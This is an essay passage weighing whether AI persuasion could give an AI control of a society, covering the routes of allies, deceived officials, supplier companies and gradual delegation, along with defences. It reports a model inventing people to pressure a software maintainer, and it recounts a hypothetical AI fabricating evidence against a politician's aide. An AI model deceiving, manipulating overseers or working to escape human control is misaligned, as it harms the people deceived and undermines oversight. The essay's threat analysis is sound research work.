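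The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that machines are faster than people but thought speed was irrelevant to most tasks. In typed persuasion, speed seems to have mattered a great deal, because the AI lost all of its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and as briefly as they did. The AI's effect was also more than one and a half times that of world-class debaters, which should not have been possible if trained people were already close to the limit.

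Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contains a possible answer. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that evolution had no particular reason to make people as good as possible at tasks such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability does not depend only on biology, because people improve by using tools, including AI. For them, the relevant comparison is therefore between an AI and a trained person with an AI to help. None of the large experiments made this comparison, and the experts in them could not even paste in prepared text. But a canvasser with a chatbot might do well just by sending whatever the chatbot wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a chess player teamed with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it.

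By November 2026 their case depended less on there being a limit to AI's abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against its risks. The *Guide* had already argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design.

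This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence turns directly into power. But many of the outside limits are people, such as an inspector, a regulator or the engineer beside the switch. An AI that could persuade these people would remove those limits without improving its design. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged something like this in 2025, when they wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. They still need their prediction to hold for the people who guard the system, even if it fails for everyone else.

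### What a persuader would still lack

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy, distinguishes three orders of control in an essay for the Internet Governance Project. The first is the control that a single person or machine has over its own behaviour, as when someone eats because they are hungry or a guided missile follows its target. The second arises when many people pursue their own purposes while depending on what others do. Their interactions produce prices, laws, languages and bureaucracies, which direct everyone's behaviour without anyone controlling them. The third is public policy, through which people try to change the results of the other two. Its influence is weak and indirect because policymakers know too little, have interests of their own and must act through political institutions.

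Persuasion works on individuals, but much of what a society does comes from Mueller's second order. In a traffic jam, for example, nearly every driver already wants the jam to end, so an AI that convinced them all that jams are bad would change nothing. It would have to get some of them to leave home at six, and to keep doing so once the roads had cleared and leaving at eight looked attractive again.

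Mueller also argues that people will stay in charge because only living things have purposes of their own, while a machine has the purposes people give it and can be switched off. This argument is less reassuring, because a machine can deceive people while pursuing a purpose they gave it. Claude Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer while working on a task that the UK's AI Security Institute had set. The model came up with the deception itself, and knowing that people had set the task would not have helped the maintainer.

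Critics say a controller needs more than words. People have to listen, which the reach calculation showed to be rare so far. The controller's decisions have to be binding, and as Searle and Bourdieu explained, good wording does not give anyone the authority to issue a judgment or a law. Somebody has to enforce the decisions against those who refuse. A great many people have to keep doing the right things at the right times for years, and opponents must not organise.

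In "AI Can't Beat Stupid" (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that in stories about an AI takeover, only the humans meet friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a few loyal men and relied on informants, spies and officers who each had a reason to report good news, so he badly misjudged whether the Ukrainians would fight. An AI that could act only through people would also depend on such reports, and some of its helpers would cheat it.

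Putin kept control of Russia despite his mistake. He had police, courts and television, so he could be wrong about a neighbouring country for years without losing power. The example supports Elkus's claim that cleverness does not make other people predictable. But friction is a bigger obstacle to gaining control than to keeping it, because a ruler who already has the means of enforcement can survive very bad predictions, as Putin did.

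In Elkus's smaller, more encouraging example, Uber and Lyft drivers worked out how the companies' software set fares, then acted together to set off price surges. They only needed to talk to each other, not to out-argue the software or understand it in detail. A persuader that speaks to people one at a time has no obvious way to stop them from talking to each other. Elkus also points out that people would have their own AI to help them deceive the machine. He admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

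The philosopher Dan Williams says in Hear This Idea's interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* that people tend to reject what others tell them unless it fits what they already believe. A speaker can overcome this with an argument the listener finds convincing or a reputation for being reliable. People also adjust their trust to the situation. Williams, for example, considers his mother extraordinarily trustworthy but would not believe her in a poker game.

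Williams, speaking before the large experiments, expected AI's persuasiveness to level off fairly soon because a persuader can only use the good evidence that exists. That now looks doubtful, since false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and a model can always make up more false claims. His point about time has held up better. People trust a source less once they discover it has misled them, and anyone trying to steer a country for decades gives them many chances to discover it.

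Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that bypass this vigilance without any deception. A patient, knowledgeable assistant doesn't put people on their guard the way a hurried salesman does. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), Williams himself remains broadly sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but says he knows of no decisive argument against it.

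An AI could also damage a society without controlling it. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about AI swinging elections than about a slow loss of trust in institutions. But people who trust nobody are hard to govern, and they would be no easier for an AI to govern than for a human government, even if the AI had helped cause their distrust.

People who take the control claim seriously have four main replies. In each, the AI gets what it lacks from people or institutions that already have it, and it does not need to persuade a whole population to obey.

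### Ambitious allies

An AI cannot stand for office or lead a march, but it could help somebody who can. Outsiders can gain enormous power, as Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler did. An AI that was only slightly better than the best human strategists could look for people with similar ambitions, write their speeches, introduce them to each other and wait for a crisis. If most of them failed, it could concentrate on the few who were making progress. In this argument, the AI only has to use language to persuade an ally, who then supplies the authority and later the police.

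Governments have tried to influence other societies through human allies. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin travel home from Switzerland across its territory, hoping that he would disrupt Russia's part in the First World War. Lenin took power in November and made peace the following March. But by the autumn of 1918 his embassy in Berlin was helping German revolutionaries, and Germany expelled the ambassador a few days before the Kaiser abdicated. Germany got the peace it wanted, but it never controlled Lenin, because he no longer needed its help once he had a state.

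An AI might have more control over its ally than the German government had over Lenin. It could advise him every day, know all his plans and run so much of his organisation that he could not manage without it. He would still have a reason to look for another adviser as soon as he suspected it had its own aims, and he could hire a rival model more easily than Lenin could have found another route to Russia. Rival systems would also work for his opponents. If they were equally good, the contest would again depend on money, luck and what voters wanted.

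Backing many people at once also increases the risk of exposure. If an AI had secret arrangements with 200 people, and each had a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. But secrecy may be unnecessary. Campaigns already pay for AI help openly, and a model advising all the candidates could have influence whoever won.

The most worrying possibility is that rival politicians would all listen to the same adviser, because their rivalry would then be no defence against its influence.

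### Advisers to a few officials

Gaining control of a country sometimes depends on persuading one person. The Nazi party lost about two million votes between the two German elections of 1932. But President Hindenburg, who was 85, had the power to appoint the chancellor, and the following January a few people persuaded him to appoint Hitler. One of them was Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who expected to manage Hitler afterwards. The party's mass support had made Hitler worth appointing, but the last step required changing only Hindenburg's mind.

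*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) applies this kind of argument to AI. Its author has run exercises in which people play out a future where AI does every job a person can do remotely. The author thinks most players underestimate how persuasive such systems would be, imagining a salesman rather than an adviser who has nearly always been right.

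In the essay's main example, an AI wants a politician to believe that a longtime aide is undermining her. It has earned her trust. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and when her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the AI spent hours helping her limit the damage. Now it tells her about the aide. Her chief of staff has noticed the aide's frequent absences, a think tank has published graphs showing that his foreign policy advice was poor, and constituents are writing in about an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the case in his defence, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find. She does not know that much of this evidence comes from the AI, directly or indirectly.

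A little arithmetic shows why this could work without any eloquence. Suppose she begins by thinking that there is a 2 per cent chance that the aide is disloyal, and then hears six reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, she should multiply the odds by three for each of them:

(2 ÷ 98) × 3⁶ ≈ 14.9.

Odds of 14.9 to 1 are a probability of about 94 per cent. But if all six repeat one claim by the AI, they count only once, and the probability is about 6 per cent even if she takes that claim at face value. If she still arrived at 94 per cent, she would be reasoning correctly from a false belief about where her information came from. According to a comment in the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, the AI may not need much persuasive skill if it has earned trust through visible success and controls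 what people see.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, most of which the author states. The AI has to be hostile, very capable and present in most of what the politician reads. The author also focuses on a pessimistic case in which different AIs help each other deceive people. Governments are adopting the technology. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would have leading AI models on all its networks, including classified ones. Heads of AI companies would also be tempting targets, since they decide what happens to the models. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that "super persuasive" AIs would win over many people, possibly including him, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he gave no evidence.

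A second AI from another company could expose the lie if it could see the original documents and was not cooperating with the first. According to the essay, a politician who watched two AIs disagree might be paralysed or simply pick a favourite. But she would not have to decide which was right. She could treat the disagreement as a sign that something was wrong, even if she didn't know what, and ring the think tank to ask who made the graphs.

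The other worry is that officials who stop to check will lose out to those who trust their AI and move faster. This is plausible for a trading firm, but a minister seldom loses office for taking an extra week to dismiss someone. She could accept the AI's help with most of her work and make her own enquiries before the few decisions that would be hard to reverse. These checks would protect her much less against an AI that misled her slightly in many routine decisions.

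Even if an AI completely deceives some officials, others may not obey them. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB joined an attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. It collapsed in three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which crowds were defending. The plotters had far more formal authority than an AI would gain by convincing a minister or two, but they still needed thousands of people to carry out their orders.

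That protection could disappear if machines did the enforcing. Mueller mentions armed drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 and, according to a UN report, needed no connection to an operator. He uses them to argue, rightly, that responsibility stays with the people who program and deploy such weapons. But a drone will not refuse an order because there are families in the crowd, so an adviser who had deceived one general would be much more dangerous if the general no longer needed soldiers.

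### The companies that supply the arguments

The companies that build AI could hold control, rather than the AI itself. Robin McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, thinks the danger comes mainly from the few companies able to build leading models. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna accepts that AI may never be much more persuasive than people, and considers a favourable case in which it gives only genuine reasons and its owners mean well.

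People cannot think of every argument about taxes or vaccines for themselves, so they rely on newspapers, universities, think tanks and friends. McKenna calls this the marketplace of arguments. It works well if people hear a fair sample of the arguments on each side. A company with a language model can produce huge numbers of arguments at almost no cost, but very few organisations can afford to build such a model. McKenna fears that a handful of companies could therefore decide which arguments most people ever hear. The companies could do this without lying or even arguing badly, and the people they convinced might be responding reasonably to the arguments they heard.

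McKenna is right about the concentration of power but may be wrong about where it lies. Arguments are already plentiful, and even a small, free model can produce persuasive ones. An audience is much harder to get, so the company with the most popular assistant has the most power over which arguments people hear.

Competition between AI assistants helps prevent control of a society if people use more than one, or at least hear from friends who use a different one. It helps less if people choose the assistant that agrees with them. Having several companies with different opinions would make it harder for any one of them to control the country, but each might still have great influence over its own customers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn of a similar problem in politics, where access to the most capable AI might matter more than having the stronger case or the better advocates.

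A company that could win most arguments would be very powerful in a democracy, but it would still have no means of enforcement. A court could fine it, and a legislature could break it up or make it publish the instructions it gives its model. The company's best defence would be to persuade the legislators, as industries have long done without AI. If its assistant also briefed those legislators, the public would lose one of its main protections.

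Governments are in a different position, because they already have authority and police. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Williams says that most discussion of AI concerns false ideas that challenge the establishment, whereas for most of history the greater problem has been rulers who imposed ideas that suited them. AI could help rulers watch public conversation and pick out dissent. A state that also decided what every assistant said would have nearly everything that critics think control requires. Its control would not depend mainly on persuasion, though, because it could frighten the people it failed to convince into silence. The main defences would be private conversation and foreign models, though a government can ban foreign models more easily.

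### Handing over decisions without any persuasion

People can also give AI power over their lives without it changing their minds about anything. Jones and Bergen expect people who use models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners to begin trusting and deferring to them. This can start with sensible uses. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who has asked Claude to question him about how a colleague he was annoyed with might be feeling. He says this helped when he and the colleague talked. Clark used the exchange to think about the colleague for himself, but someone busier might ask Claude only what to say.

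Institutions have stronger reasons to hand over decisions, because checking an AI's work takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or competitors that skip the approval get ahead. They still expect businesses to keep control, since a badly supervised AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record.

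This check works against systems that fail visibly. It offers little protection against one that works well, because each year of good performance gives people a reason to remove another supervisor. The check can also be slow. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, though doctors were still there to treat those patients. A hospital that had used the program for twenty years and stopped training people to recognise sepsis would have been much less able to catch the cases it missed.

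Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, describes a general version of this worry in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of weak points in the argument that AI threatens human survival. In the argument she outlines, very capable systems gradually gain power and resources because their intelligence makes these easier for them to get than for most people. The systems don't have to persuade anyone for this to happen. For example, a bank might let a model manage its loans because the model loses less money, and other banks would then have to do the same.

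But people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Grace imagines a world in which one AI tries to make Walmart profitable, another directs traffic and a third tries to win an election for the Democrats, and none of them has any goal beyond its job. A country run by thousands of such systems might be very hard for its citizens to change. It would resemble Mueller's second order of control, in which everybody's actions depend on a system that nobody directs. That could be a serious misfortune, but no AI could determine what the population did.

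Influence over people would become control of a society if the AI systems began to act together, or if most of them came from one supplier that could change them all overnight. Using several suppliers makes this less likely, although their models might still make the same mistakes if they had learned from similar data. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend precautions that don't depend on the people in charge out-arguing an AI system. Engineers already use these precautions elsewhere, and they include giving each system access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

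An institution also needs to be able to manage without its AI system, because otherwise it can't make much use of its right to switch the system off. A hospital could test this with a yearly drill in which it turns its AI off for a day, with extra staff on hand. If the staff could not get through the day safely, the hospital would know that it could no longer refuse the supplier's demands.
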